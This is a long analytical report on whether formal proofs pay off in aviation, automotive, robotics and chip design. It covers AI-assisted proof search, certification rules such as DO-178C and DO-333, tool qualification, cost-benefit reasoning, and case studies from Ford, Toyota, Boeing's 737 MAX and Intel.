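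The developers ran this test themselves on five problems they chose, so the success rate could be lower on a company's models. But KeYmaera X checks every step, so a company wouldn't have to trust GPT-5's reasoning to trust a finished proof. The larger limitation is that people supplied the models and the theorems, so the $6 covers only the proof search.

### Evidence from software

There is more evidence about AI-written proofs for software. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, tested whether language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program met it. The models worked in Lean, a language whose checker rejects invalid proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 problems with up to 50 calls per problem.

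Yao did not work for the company that made the model, so this measurement is more independent than Kabra and colleagues' test, though not fully independent, because Yao's research group had helped to build the benchmark. The thesis calls for harder problems based on modern code, because the best model has solved almost all of the current ones. The specifications were also already written, whereas writing them took Scania's engineers most of their time.

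In a small, preliminary experiment on real truck software, Amilon and colleagues asked language models to write new code for their two modules, then checked it against the same contracts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took under two minutes to write a gearbox module that passed every check. OpenAI's older GPT-4o wrote one that met its contracts but broke some rules of a coding standard.

Neither model succeeded on the steering-fluid module. The proof tool ran for ten minutes on each of the three versions the paper reports without reaching a result. The tool can fail on correct code, so these versions may still be correct, but it had verified Scania's own code in about eight seconds. How easily code can be proved can therefore matter as much as whether it works.

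Even the successful gearbox module would have saved little of the two weeks, because people had written the contracts and the AI replaced only the programmer. The experiment did not test whether a language model could write the contracts from Scania's requirements. That could be difficult, because the requirements for the steering-fluid module were poor and the team struggled with them, resolving the ambiguities by reading the existing code. A model writing a new module would have no such code.

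Hickey (2026) argues in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* that AI reverses the economics of verification. In his view, proofs used to be an expensive extra, but one person can now supervise a large amount of AI work only because a proof checker catches the mistakes. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed a small group of AI agents for five weeks using ordinary consumer subscriptions. They produced a compiler with machine-checked proofs and a processor design that he submitted for manufacture.

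Hickey spent his time on the designs and the statements to prove, and never reviewed the proofs himself. He thinks people will always have to say what the system should do and check that the formal statement means the same thing. His records list more than 250 errors caught during the mathematical part of the project, such as claims that were too broad. None was an incorrect proof in the final record, because Lean would have rejected it.

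This is Hickey's report on his own project, and he says it may not apply to other researchers. He had built proof systems as an academic decades earlier, so the five weeks don't include the time he spent learning how. In the design he first submitted, only 32% of the processor's storage elements came from formally checked sources, and AI agents had written the hardware code for the rest.

### How much of the labour can AI remove?

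The evidence that AI reduces the skilled labour proofs require is strongest for proof search. For hybrid systems this evidence comes from only five problems, but the drop from three days to an hour is so large that proof search would still take much less labour even if most attempts on industrial problems failed.

AI could also make proofs cheaper to maintain. If a new proof costs $6, a company that redoes it every week would spend about $300 a year. Kabra and colleagues also tell GPT-5 to write proofs in small steps, so that the proofs keep working when KeYmaera X's automation changes. They tested new proofs, not repairs, so these savings are plausible but unproven. Someone would still have to update the model after a change like the slower brakes.

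AI should do less to reduce how much engineers have to learn. An engineer may no longer need to know proof rules, but someone still has to read a formal statement and decide whether it is the right one. At Bosch, many engineers found such statements hard to read, including some who called themselves experts. Language models can explain a formula in plain English, but the explanation might be wrong in the same way as the formula.

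The skilled labour needed to decide what to prove may be the slowest to decrease. Scania's engineers complained about poor requirements in 2018, and Amilon and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2026. A language model can suggest what an ambiguous requirement means, but only Scania's engineers can say how early they want the driver to be warned.

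## Do safety certifiers give credit for a proof?

Even a cheap proof adds cost if the firm must still run all the same tests. Whether it saves money depends on certification credit, which is a regulator's or assessor's acceptance of one piece of evidence in place of another. The possible saving is large in aviation. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), written by a team that included engineers from Airbus and Dassault, reports that projects can spend up to seven times more on verifying flight software than on other development work.

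Davis interviewed people in American aerospace about formal methods of all kinds, and 11 of their 120 comments about barriers concerned certification. Four of those 11 were that formal methods earn no credit, and three were that certification authorities are reluctant to change. Davis also recorded that assessors need training to evaluate a proof, and that nobody knows whether certification based on one would stand up in court.

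The interviews took place while the rules were changing. DO-178C, the current standard for aircraft software, and DO-333, its supplement on formal methods, are both dated December 2011. Davis had her results by April 2013, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first guidance on the new standard that September.

### One requirement under the aviation rules

American and European industry bodies wrote DO-178C together. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), following it is one acceptable way to show that software meets the law. A firm may use another if EASA agrees that it is equally safe.

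The standard divides development into steps. The firm turns the requirements for the whole system into high-level software requirements, refines those into low-level requirements, writes source code, and compiles it into the executable that runs on the aircraft. The firm must produce evidence that it has met the objectives for each step. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A and has the most objectives.

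One objective is that the executable code complies with the low-level requirements. NASA paid for *DO-333 Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller), which gives worked examples of how a proof could help meet such objectives. Engineers at Rockwell Collins applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's flight with the intended path and issues steering commands. Cofer and Miller did not attempt a complete certification, so their examples show what a firm could submit, not what a regulator has accepted.

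Such a system might contain a small function that limits the commanded bank angle, the sideways tilt of the aircraft, to 30° in either direction. The function's low-level requirement has three cases: a command above 30° becomes 30°, a command below −30° becomes −30°, and any other command stays the same.

A tester might try 45°, −45° and 10°, which together run every line of the function. DO-178C also requires robustness tests with abnormal inputs, such as "not a number", a value that computers store when a calculation like 0 ÷ 0 has no valid result. The function's checks for values above 30 and below −30 both come out false for this input, so the function returns it unchanged.

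Under DO-333, the firm can prove the requirement instead. An engineer writes a contract for the function, and a tool checks the code against it for every possible input. The proof fails and exposes the abnormal value if the contract assumes nothing about the input. If it assumes a valid number, the proof succeeds, but the firm must show that no other part of the program can send anything else.

Measures of test coverage such as MC/DC have no meaning for a proof. Moy and Ledinot describe the four activities that replace them in DO-333:

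- The firm proves each requirement completely and justifies every assumption.
- It checks that the requirements specify an output for every input. If they covered only commands above 30° and below 30°, they would leave out exactly 30°.
- It checks that outputs depend only on the intended inputs. A bank limiter that also read the airspeed would fail.
- It looks for code that no requirement calls for, using manual review or another method that is not formal.

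None of these can reveal every requirement that the engineers forgot to write.

Two further conditions appear in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010), an account of the draft by people writing it. First, engineers must check that a formal statement faithfully represents the written requirement. At Volvo, this check would have needed to catch the braking formula that used "and" where the requirement said "if".

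The other condition is that the method must be sound. This excludes several of the easier alternatives to hybrid proof, including falsification, statistical results and DryVR's learned bounds. A firm could still submit them as tests or simulations, but not as formal analysis under DO-333.

### What the firm must still test

Proof tools usually analyse source code, but the aircraft runs the executable code compiled from it. A compiler error could make the executable behave differently from the proved program, so the firm also needs evidence that the proved property still holds after compilation. Moy and Ledinot say firms rarely try to qualify the compiler because of the effort. Airbus, which has replaced some unit tests with proofs, analyses the code the compiler produces.

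To check that the compiler has preserved the program's meaning, Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, suggests using tests that the firm has to run anyway. Engineers first run them with the contracts switched on, so that the program checks each contract as it runs. A contract would very probably fail if the compiler had changed the program's meaning. The engineers then repeat the tests with the contracts switched off and compare the outputs.

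Brown and colleagues wrote that testing of the executable code "will always remain mandatory". A proof can replace tests of some properties, such as how much stack memory a program needs, but a firm still has to test the software on its real hardware. Airbus still uses tests to check timing and whether the parts of its software work together. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), by a user group for the standards, explains that the objectives for executable code are the same whether a firm uses tests or proof. A firm that uses proof must meet an additional objective when it reviews its verification results.

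The rules also make it easier to carry on with testing. EASA allows a firm with a good record under the previous standard, DO-178B, to keep using its old process for new software. But the firm can use formal methods this way only if that process already included them on an earlier certified project. A firm that wants to start using proof therefore has to move to DO-178C, while a competitor that only tests may be able to stay with DO-178B.

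In early 2017, five years after DO-333 came out, Moy wrote that no one had yet acknowledged using it in a certification project. He attributed this to a lack of agreement about how to apply it. Moy manages a proof tool called SPARK and was recommending a process built around it, so he had a reason to describe the problem as one his product could solve. Some firms may also have used DO-333 without saying so.

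### Qualifying the proof tool

If a firm relies on a tool's answer instead of checking it, the firm must show that the tool is dependable. This is called tool qualification, and DO-330 sets out how to do it. The effort depends on the software's level and on what could go wrong:

| What could go wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool could put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
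| Tool could miss an error, and the firm also uses its result to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL stands for tool qualification level, and TQL-1 is the strictest. According to a briefing by LDRA, which sells testing tools, a prover that checks Level A software needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4, because it can miss an error but can't create one. At TQL-5, the firm mainly has to show that the tool does what the firm needs. The stricter levels also require evidence about how the developers built the tool.

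The requirements are stricter for a tool that writes code for the aircraft. VeriPhy turns a hybrid proof into programs that run on the machine, so for Level A software it would need TQL-1, the strictest level, unless the firm checked those programs separately. Few university teams keep the records that this requires. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that the tool standard was based on DO-178, so developing a tool to TQL-1 resembles developing flight software. According to LDRA, a firm also has to qualify its tools again for every project, although it can reuse documents from the vendor.

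Formal tools had rarely gone through qualification when NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* began in 2014. NASA paid for trial qualifications, including one of the model checker Kind 2. A parallel project by NASA and Kestrel Technology covered another model checker and a static analyser. All of these trials simulated the process, and none led to approval for an aircraft.

The Kind 2 team also tried a way to avoid qualifying the model checker. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Kind 2 outputs its proof as a certificate, which a separate program checks. The firm then has to qualify only that program. If Kind 2 makes a mistake, the program rejects the certificate, and the firm loses some time but does not approve unsafe software.

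This approach would suit proofs written by AI. A firm could use GPT-5 to search for a hybrid proof without qualifying GPT-5, because KeYmaera X checks each step. But the firm would also have to qualify the outside programs that do KeYmaera X's arithmetic, or find a way to check their answers.

### Proofs that include the aircraft

Everything so far concerns software. A proof about the bank limiter shows that the command never exceeds 30°, but the aircraft itself may bank further. If it overshoots each command by up to 10% and a gust can add another 4°, it can reach 30 × 1.1 + 4 = 37°. The aircraft can then violate a system requirement never to bank more than 35°, even though the code meets its own requirement, because the command limit should have been about 28°.

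Dassault's experience shows where firms draw this line. Moy and Ledinot describe its experiments with proofs on flight control software for its Falcon business jets. The proofs covered a few hundred assertions about the program, mostly that values stay within certain ranges. Dassault used tests with pilots and real hardware in the loop to check how the aircraft flies.

The main guidance for whole aircraft systems is ARP4754B, which the engineering body SAE published in 2023. A firm following it works out what the aircraft must do, divides the requirements between hardware and software, and verifies the complete system. The firm can use analysis as well as testing, so it could submit a closed-loop proof as an analysis. But ARP4754B has no counterpart to DO-333 that specifies which simulations or flight tests such a proof could replace. The firm would have to negotiate this with the regulator,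 as Airbus did for its software proofs before DO-333 existed.

A closed-loop proof might earn credit at one point under the software rules. DO-178C requires the high-level software requirements to comply with the system requirements, and Brown and colleagues say formal analysis can show compliance if both are written formally. To show that a 28° command limit keeps the aircraft below 35°, an engineer needs a model of how the aircraft rolls, which makes the analysis a hybrid proof. This is an interpretation of the rules, which don't explicitly promise credit, so a firm would want the regulator's agreement before relying on it.

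The need for such analysis has probably grown. Rushby, a specialist in formal methods, argued in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that changes in aircraft and air traffic control were making certification harder, mainly because systems interact more. A proof about one program can't reveal problems that arise between systems.

### Which of the 2013 complaints still apply?

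DO-333 and the documents around it have answered most of the complaints about software, at least on paper:

| Complaint in Davis's survey | Position since then |
|---|---|
| Formal methods earn no credit | DO-333 offers credit for proofs about software, but closed-loop proofs have no equivalent |
| Authorities are reluctant to change | EASA accepts DO-333, and Moy reported in 2017 that American and European authorities looked favourably on firms that use proof |
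| Assessors lack training and don't know the methods | Cofer and Miller's examples are meant to help them, but reading examples is no substitute for training |
| Tool qualification is uncertain | DO-330 provides rules, and NASA's trials show how to apply them |
| Authorities in different countries must agree | EASA has matched its guidance to the American version as far as practicable |
| A proof may not stand up in court | DO-333 does not settle this |
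| Export controls make it hard to work with foreign partners | DO-333 does not affect this |

The most important change is to credit. Wagner and colleagues explain that a firm no longer has to justify formal methods as an alternative to the standard approach. However, people who wanted this change helped write it. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists members of the drafting group from Airbus, Rockwell Collins and AdaCore, all of which had already worked on formal methods. Their support does not show that ordinary aviation suppliers wanted to use proofs and were held back by the old rules.

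The doubt about courts would be greater for a hybrid proof. After an accident, lawyers could dispute whether the model represented the real aircraft, and a certificate showing that the proof was correct would not show that the model was accurate.

### Cars

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. It rates each hazard from ASIL A, the least demanding level, to ASIL D. For checking individual units of software, the 2018 edition grades the methods like this:

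| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Semi-formal verification | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Testing against requirements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Semi-formal verification uses models, such as most Simulink diagrams, whose notation has fixed rules but an incomplete mathematical meaning. Under ISO 26262, a firm chooses a suitable combination of methods, so it can reach ASIL D without proving anything. This supports the complaint from Scania's engineers that process standards do not require formal methods. Even if a firm uses a proof, the standard still strongly recommends testing. For the design of the whole system, it recommends simulation and tests on prototype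 vehicles.

A car can also be dangerous when nothing has failed, for example if its camera can't see well enough in fog. Under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers this problem, the manufacturer looks for both known and unknown hazardous situations and has to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. A closed-loop proof could help with a known situation, such as braking behind another car, but not with one that nobody has put into the model.

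UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving products, gives manufacturers more freedom to choose their evidence. The manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, which can include a hybrid-systems proof. The standard gives the proof no fixed weight, so the assessor has to judge how much it adds, including whether the model's assumptions hold on real roads.

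The law matters as much as these voluntary standards. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator can test them afterwards and order a recall. A manufacturer therefore doesn't need permission to rely on a proof, but if the regulator tests the car, it has to pass with or without one. For example, the federal braking standard requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 m on a dry track, which is an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s². A stopping-distance proof has to assume a figure like this, so the test could provide evidence for that assumption.

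In Europe, an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it. European law allows manufacturers to replace some physical tests with simulations if they first compare the simulations with real tests. It has no equivalent explicit provision for closed-loop proofs.

### Robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces where companies install them. It includes rules for robots that slow down or stop when a person approaches, a closed-loop problem very similar to that of the car and the obstacle. But the standard already gives a formula for the minimum distance between robot and person. The formula adds how far the person can walk before the robot stops, how far the robot moves before it reacts and while it is stopping, and allowances for errors and for how far someone can reach before a sensor detects them.

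If a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm moving at 1 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The robot covers 0.1 m before it reacts and 0.15 m while it slows down evenly. The minimum distance is 0.89 m plus the allowances. An engineer has to measure the robot's stopping performance and do this calculation, but doesn't have to prove the formula. For ordinary installations, a hybrid proof would repeat work already done in writing the standard.

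### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C does not fit neural networks well. It requires engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but a network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that nobody wrote individually. Measures of test coverage also fit poorly, because a few tests can exercise every line of a network's code without showing much about its behaviour.

Regulators are still working out what to accept instead. EASA published guidance for less autonomous uses of machine learning in 2024 and proposed more general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have also been preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. EASA has been open to formal methods. In 2023 it published a report with Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, on how formal methods could support the approval of trained networks, for example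 by proving that small changes to the input cannot cause large changes in the output.

Such a proof still covers only the controller. The output of a network that limits the bank angle may be stable for every small change in the sensor readings, but a gust can still push the aircraft past 35°.

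## Does a proof bring a firm enough benefit to pay for itself?

A firm with a suitable tool, a model, a requirement and the right staff still has to decide whether a proof is worth its price. It gains if

ΔP × L + K > C

where:

- ΔP is the fall in the probability of a failure, beyond what testing already achieves;
- L is what the failure would cost the firm, including recalls, compensation and lost sales;
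- K is the cost of the testing that the firm can skip through certification credit;
- C is the cost of the proof, including the model, the requirement and later repairs.

Take an invented example. After normal testing, a braking system has a 1% chance of a fault that would lead to a $500 million recall, and a proof would prevent one in five of these faults. ΔP is then 0.2%, and ΔP × L is $1 million. If the proof costs $2 million and saves no testing, the firm is better off without it. Changing any one of the other numbers can reverse the decision:

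| Invented case, in millions of dollars | ΔP × L | K | C | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| The firm skips tests worth $1.5 million | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| AI cuts the cost of the proof to $0.8 million | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| The recall would cost $2 billion | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gives a simpler version of the inequality, writing that for most systems the expected cost of bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proof techniques that would eliminate them. He is discussing software in general, and his example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that would be $4 million, or about $460 a line.

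ΔP is the hardest of the four terms to measure because it depends on which faults would have survived testing. Most of the evidence is about controller software, and very little comes from closed-loop models.

### Faults that testing misses

Ford and RWTH Aachen University carried out two studies of controllers alone, without the vehicle. In one, researchers checked 112 requirements for two prototype features. One feature disconnects the engine from the wheels to save fuel when the driver is neither accelerating nor braking, and the other controls the clutch. They ran BTC's commercial model checker on about 7,000 lines of C code that Ford had generated from Simulink models.

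They found 20 inconsistencies between the code and the requirements, and traced all of them to the Simulink models. Some were ordinary slips, such as < instead of ≤. Four were unexpected delays, although a delay of one or two time steps is often acceptable in practice. In another case the requirement was wrong, because someone had corrected a logical error in the code but not in the requirements document.

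The tool could also check requirements across different parameter settings, which would be hard to do with tests. The clutch controller has 151 parameters that engineers can adjust when they tune the car. When the team let these vary instead of holding them fixed, five clutch requirements that had seemed to hold failed for some settings.

However, the 20 inconsistencies don't give a value for ΔP. Both features were prototypes, so Ford's later tests might have found the same faults. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (Berger, Nellen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to the two studies, explains that the project covered only features that were not critical to safety, so L may also have been small.

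For 29 requirements, the tool produced only a bounded proof, which covers a limited number of time steps after the software starts. In one case the proof covered 151 steps, or about 1.5 seconds of operation, with the parameters fixed, but only eight steps when they could vary. Typical delays in the model ranged from 50 milliseconds to 5 seconds, and the team shortened them all to 50 milliseconds to make verification easier. A bounded proof could therefore miss a fault that first appears after two seconds.

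The share of requirements that a tool can settle also limits ΔP. Westhofen, Berger and Katoen (2020), in *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, report that open-source model checkers settled at most 20% of the requirements for code generated from car controllers. One checker that they extended settled 63%, and BTC's commercial tool covered 80%. If failures were spread evenly across the requirements, a firm using an unmodified open-source tool could prevent at most a fifth of the failures.

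The other Ford study was better designed to measure ΔP. *Formal Verification of Automotive Simulink Controller Models* (Nellen, Rambow and colleagues, 2018) examined a park-assist model that had already been tested, so any new fault would be one the tests had missed. But the feature was again a prototype, and the main finding was that a gap between what Simulink Design Verifier offered and what industry typically needs "hindered the successful application" of the tool. The study is therefore better evidence about C than about ΔP.

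### Comparing proof with good and bad testing

The comparison by Nejati and colleagues on mostly open-loop aerospace models is more direct. Their model checker found no violation that the automated searches had missed, so it would have prevented no additional failures for a firm that already ran all those searches. Proving requirements would give the firm more confidence in the product but would not change how likely the product is to fail.

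The result depends on how thorough the searches are, and Nejati and colleagues repeated each one 30 times. Based on the searches' success rates, a firm that ran each search once would find about 32 of the 40 violations on average, and only about one of the six in the autopilot's switching logic. The model checker quickly found all six, so this firm could use it to find about five more violations with very little extra effort.

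A comparison funded by the US Air Force was much more favourable to proof. Cofer, Whalen and Miller report that two teams checked the same requirements for the part of a drone's flight control system that compares three sensors and decides which to trust. The model-checking team found 12 errors in one-third less time than the testing team, which found none. Cofer and colleagues were developing the model-checking method, so they had an interest in the result.

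Nejati and colleagues' set included a similar monitor for three sensors, in which search and model checking found the same single violation. The two monitors may have had different faults, but the quality of the testing probably matters too. A guided search that runs thousands of simulations usually leaves fewer faults for a proof to find than a tester who chooses inputs by hand. ΔP should therefore shrink as firms adopt better testing, even if the proof tools stay the same.

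### A rare fault at Toyota

Proofs should be most useful for faults that appear only in unusual conditions. *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification*, a set of conference slides by Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues (2016), describes one such fault, which appeared in a Toyota sensor-calibration module only under a rare operating pattern. The fault had already been found during development when Yamaguchi analysed it with a model checker. The case is therefore evidence that model checking can deal with a rare fault, but not that Toyota would otherwise have sold cars with it.

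The analysis took 560 minutes for one module. Half of that went on working out what the tool's counterexamples meant for the complete system. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost about $930, which is tiny compared with the cost of a recall. However, Yamaguchi knew which module to look at. A firm that didn't know would have to check every module, and a large controller may have hundreds.

The same slides describe a closed-loop trial that connected an engine controller with 300,000 lines of C code to a simulated engine. The team planted a rare fault in the controller. The model checker examined one module by itself and reported a failure at an atmospheric pressure of 3.5 bar, more than three times the pressure at sea level. To rule out such impossible cases, the team used simulations to estimate the range of each input, then ran the model checker again. Finally, they searched for a run of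 the whole system that would lead to the reported failure.

This combined method found the planted fault over 20 minutes faster than simulation-based search alone. Search alone also found the fault, so the benefit was speed. The method also isn't a proof of the complete system, because simulations may underestimate the range of an input.

### Failures that begin with a wrong requirement

In the invented braking example, a proof prevents one in five of the faults that survive testing. A sceptic would say the real share is much lower for the most expensive failures, because these often come from wrong assumptions or requirements, which a proof does not check.

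Some evidence supports this view. Jin, Donzé and colleagues write in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* that the requirements for industrial control systems are often imprecise, still changing or simply unknown. At Ford, roughly half of the written requirements in the two studies were ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent.

But the researchers found those problems because they were trying to write the requirements formally. Preparing for a proof can therefore prevent some failures that the proof would not. This preparation is also a large part of the cost, however. In the study of the fuel-saving and clutch features, the team spent more than 70% of its time analysing and formalising requirements. A firm could also improve its requirements this way and skip the proof.

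The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful test of the sceptic's argument because its failure involved software, a sensor and the motion of the aircraft. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the air. It relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor was wrong, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

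By all accounts, MCAS did what Boeing's requirements specified, so a proof that its code met those requirements would have succeeded without making the aircraft any less dangerous.

A closed-loop proof might have helped, depending on what the engineers put in the model. If they had assumed the sensor was always right, the model would have left out the dangerous case. If they had allowed for a faulty sensor but kept Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within a few seconds, they might still have proved the system safe. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption had left out the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

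Suppose the engineers had instead allowed for a pilot who only partly corrects each movement. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° and act again five seconds after the pilot's last correction. If the pilot reverses only 2° each time, the error grows by 0.5° per cycle and reaches 5° after ten cycles. No invariant confining the stabiliser to safe limits can hold in this model, so the proof would have failed and exposed the danger. But engineers who had thought of a faulty sensor and an imperfect pilot could have found the problem with this arithmetic alone.

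One error on the 737 MAX was different because the software did not meet its requirements, as Boeing later acknowledged. The aircraft was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but on most of them the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. A proof or a well-chosen test could have caught this error. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the first crash, because the warning might have helped mechanics identify the faulty sensor.

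The sceptic is largely right about the main cause of the crashes, but the 737 MAX also shows how large L can be. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. A $2 million proof would pay for itself against that loss if it lowered the probability of the failure by 0.011 percentage points, or about one in 9,000. Few firms face losses this large, though, and it is easy to pick the right proof after the accident.

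### What testing cannot establish

The main reply to the sceptic is that testing cannot show that failures are extremely rare. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual target for large passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

To be 95% confident of meeting that target, a firm would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure. This is 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand. If the firm instead ran several separately written versions of the program and let them vote, it would have to show that the versions almost never fail together, which also takes an impossible amount of testing.

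Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation asks how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe:

1. Let R be the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. A fleet with that rate would complete n miles without a death with probability (1 − R)ⁿ.
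2. The fleet has to drive far enough for this probability to fall to 5%, so (1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Solving for n gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − R), which is about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

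A large company can now drive these distances. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. But a company collects most of this evidence after putting the cars on public roads, and it changes the software along the way. Strictly speaking, the miles driven by an old version provide little evidence about a fault introduced in the latest one.

A hybrid proof avoids the wait because it covers rare combinations of speed, distance and timing as well as common ones. But it cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion by itself. If a car's brakes deliver less than the assumed b in one stop out of a million, the stopping-distance proof doesn't apply to that stop. The proof does let the firm concentrate its tests on the brakes and sensors instead of trying to cover every situation on the road.

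The limits of testing also make ΔP in the inequality uncertain. Suppose a fleet of aircraft will fly 50 million hours in its lifetime. The firm should expect five crashes if its software causes one every ten million hours, but only 0.05 if it causes one every billion hours. Ruling out the higher rate would take 30 million hours of testing without a failure, which no realistic test programme could provide. The firm therefore can't determine from testing whether a proof would be worth billions of dollars or almost nothing.

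A cautious firm might buy the proof as a kind of insurance, but it can also sell its product without resolving the uncertainty. Aviation software rules require evidence that a firm has met a list of objectives, not a measured failure rate, and American car makers don't have to demonstrate a death rate before they sell a car. Butler and Finelli's argument creates demand for proof only if a regulator, insurer or customer asks for evidence that testing can't supply.

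### Savings in testing

A firm can estimate K more easily than ΔP because it knows what its tests cost. Berger and colleagues argue that engineers should not have to write test inputs by hand for a requirement they have already proved. Their prototype tool also generates tests from the same formal requirement that the proof uses. This could save labour even where a standard still calls for the tests to be run.

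The tool also reduces C. Engineers write each requirement by filling in one of a few sentence patterns, such as "if A has been valid for 50 milliseconds, then B is valid for one step". The tool translates it for two verification tools, so engineers don't have to formalise it twice. These patterns covered more than 90% of the requirements for three Ford features, and most of the requirements were simply that a condition must always hold. All of this applies to controllers that update in discrete steps. A closed-loop proof would also need a plant model, and its cost would have to be weighed against the same savings.

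Such savings matter most for products whose failures cost little. If L is small, even a large ΔP adds little, so K has to cover most of the cost. Chiari and colleagues list uncertainty about the return on investment outside safety-critical applications as a barrier to formal methods.

### Losses that fall on other people

L includes only the firm's own losses. Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality, which is a harm that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it. Users bear much of the harm from a software failure, and passers-by may too if the software controls a car or a robot.

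Suppose that the $500 million failure in the braking example would also cost other people $1.5 billion. With ΔP at 0.2%, the proof is worth $4 million to everyone together but only $1 million to the firm. If the proof cost $2 million, it would benefit society, but the firm would not buy it.

Bankruptcy can weaken the incentive further. A start-up worth $50 million can't lose more than that, however much damage its robot causes. Its expected benefit from the same proof is at most 0.2% of $50 million, or $100,000. A large manufacturer with an identical robot has more to lose, and so more reason to pay for the proof.

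Lawsuits, fines and recalls make firms bear more of the damage they cause. US transport officials valued preventing a death at roughly $11 million at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, which puts the 346 deaths at about $3.8 billion. Boeing's own estimated loss was several times as large, mainly because regulators grounded every 737 MAX and Boeing had to compensate airlines. Aircraft makers therefore already have a strong financial reason to prevent crashes. If they rarely buy closed-loop proofs, it is more likely because they expect a small ΔP, earn little certification credit or face high costs.

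The incentive is probably weaker for cars. Crashes happen one at a time, often with a driver who can be blamed, and investigators may never notice that a controller braked slightly too late. Making the manufacturer liable for more of these crashes would raise L, but it might not raise it enough to justify a proof. Kleppmann adds that formal verification has been "very hard and expensive", which would be an obstacle even if developers paid for all the damage their bugs cause.

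## Where has industry adopted formal proof, and what was different there?

A few organisations have paid for formal proofs, and comparing these cases is a way to test the explanations for why others haven't. Intel proves parts of its processors correct, and Airbus proves properties of its flight software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded proofs about the software of a small drone and a helicopter. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a hybrid-systems proof about ACAS X, which warns pilots of approaching aircraft. The ACAS X proof covers physical motion, while the others cover only chips or software.

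### Intel's processors

In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374, when the answer is 1.33382. The cause was five missing entries in a look-up table. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, but it eventually offered to replace the faulty chips and took a charge of $475 million.

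McLellan (2019) writes in *Formally Verifying Processor Security* that Intel's managers were determined not to let this happen again, and that the company began proving properties of the Pentium's arithmetic unit in 1996. His post appeared on the blog of Cadence, which sells verification tools to chip makers.

Intel expanded the work gradually, according to *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009), an account by its own engineers. The proofs for the Pentium Pro were a one-off research project. The product team took over the job for the Pentium 4. By the Core i7, Intel relied mainly on proof for the execution cluster, which carries out the processor's individual operations, and had dropped coverage-driven testing there entirely.

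The Core i7 has more than 2,700 of these operations. One that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, so a chip that tested one per clock cycle would need more than 10³¹ years to test them all. Before manufacture, engineers can only simulate the chip, at two or three cycles per second instead of 2.66 billion. All of a large server farm's simulation during a project adds up to a few minutes of real operation.

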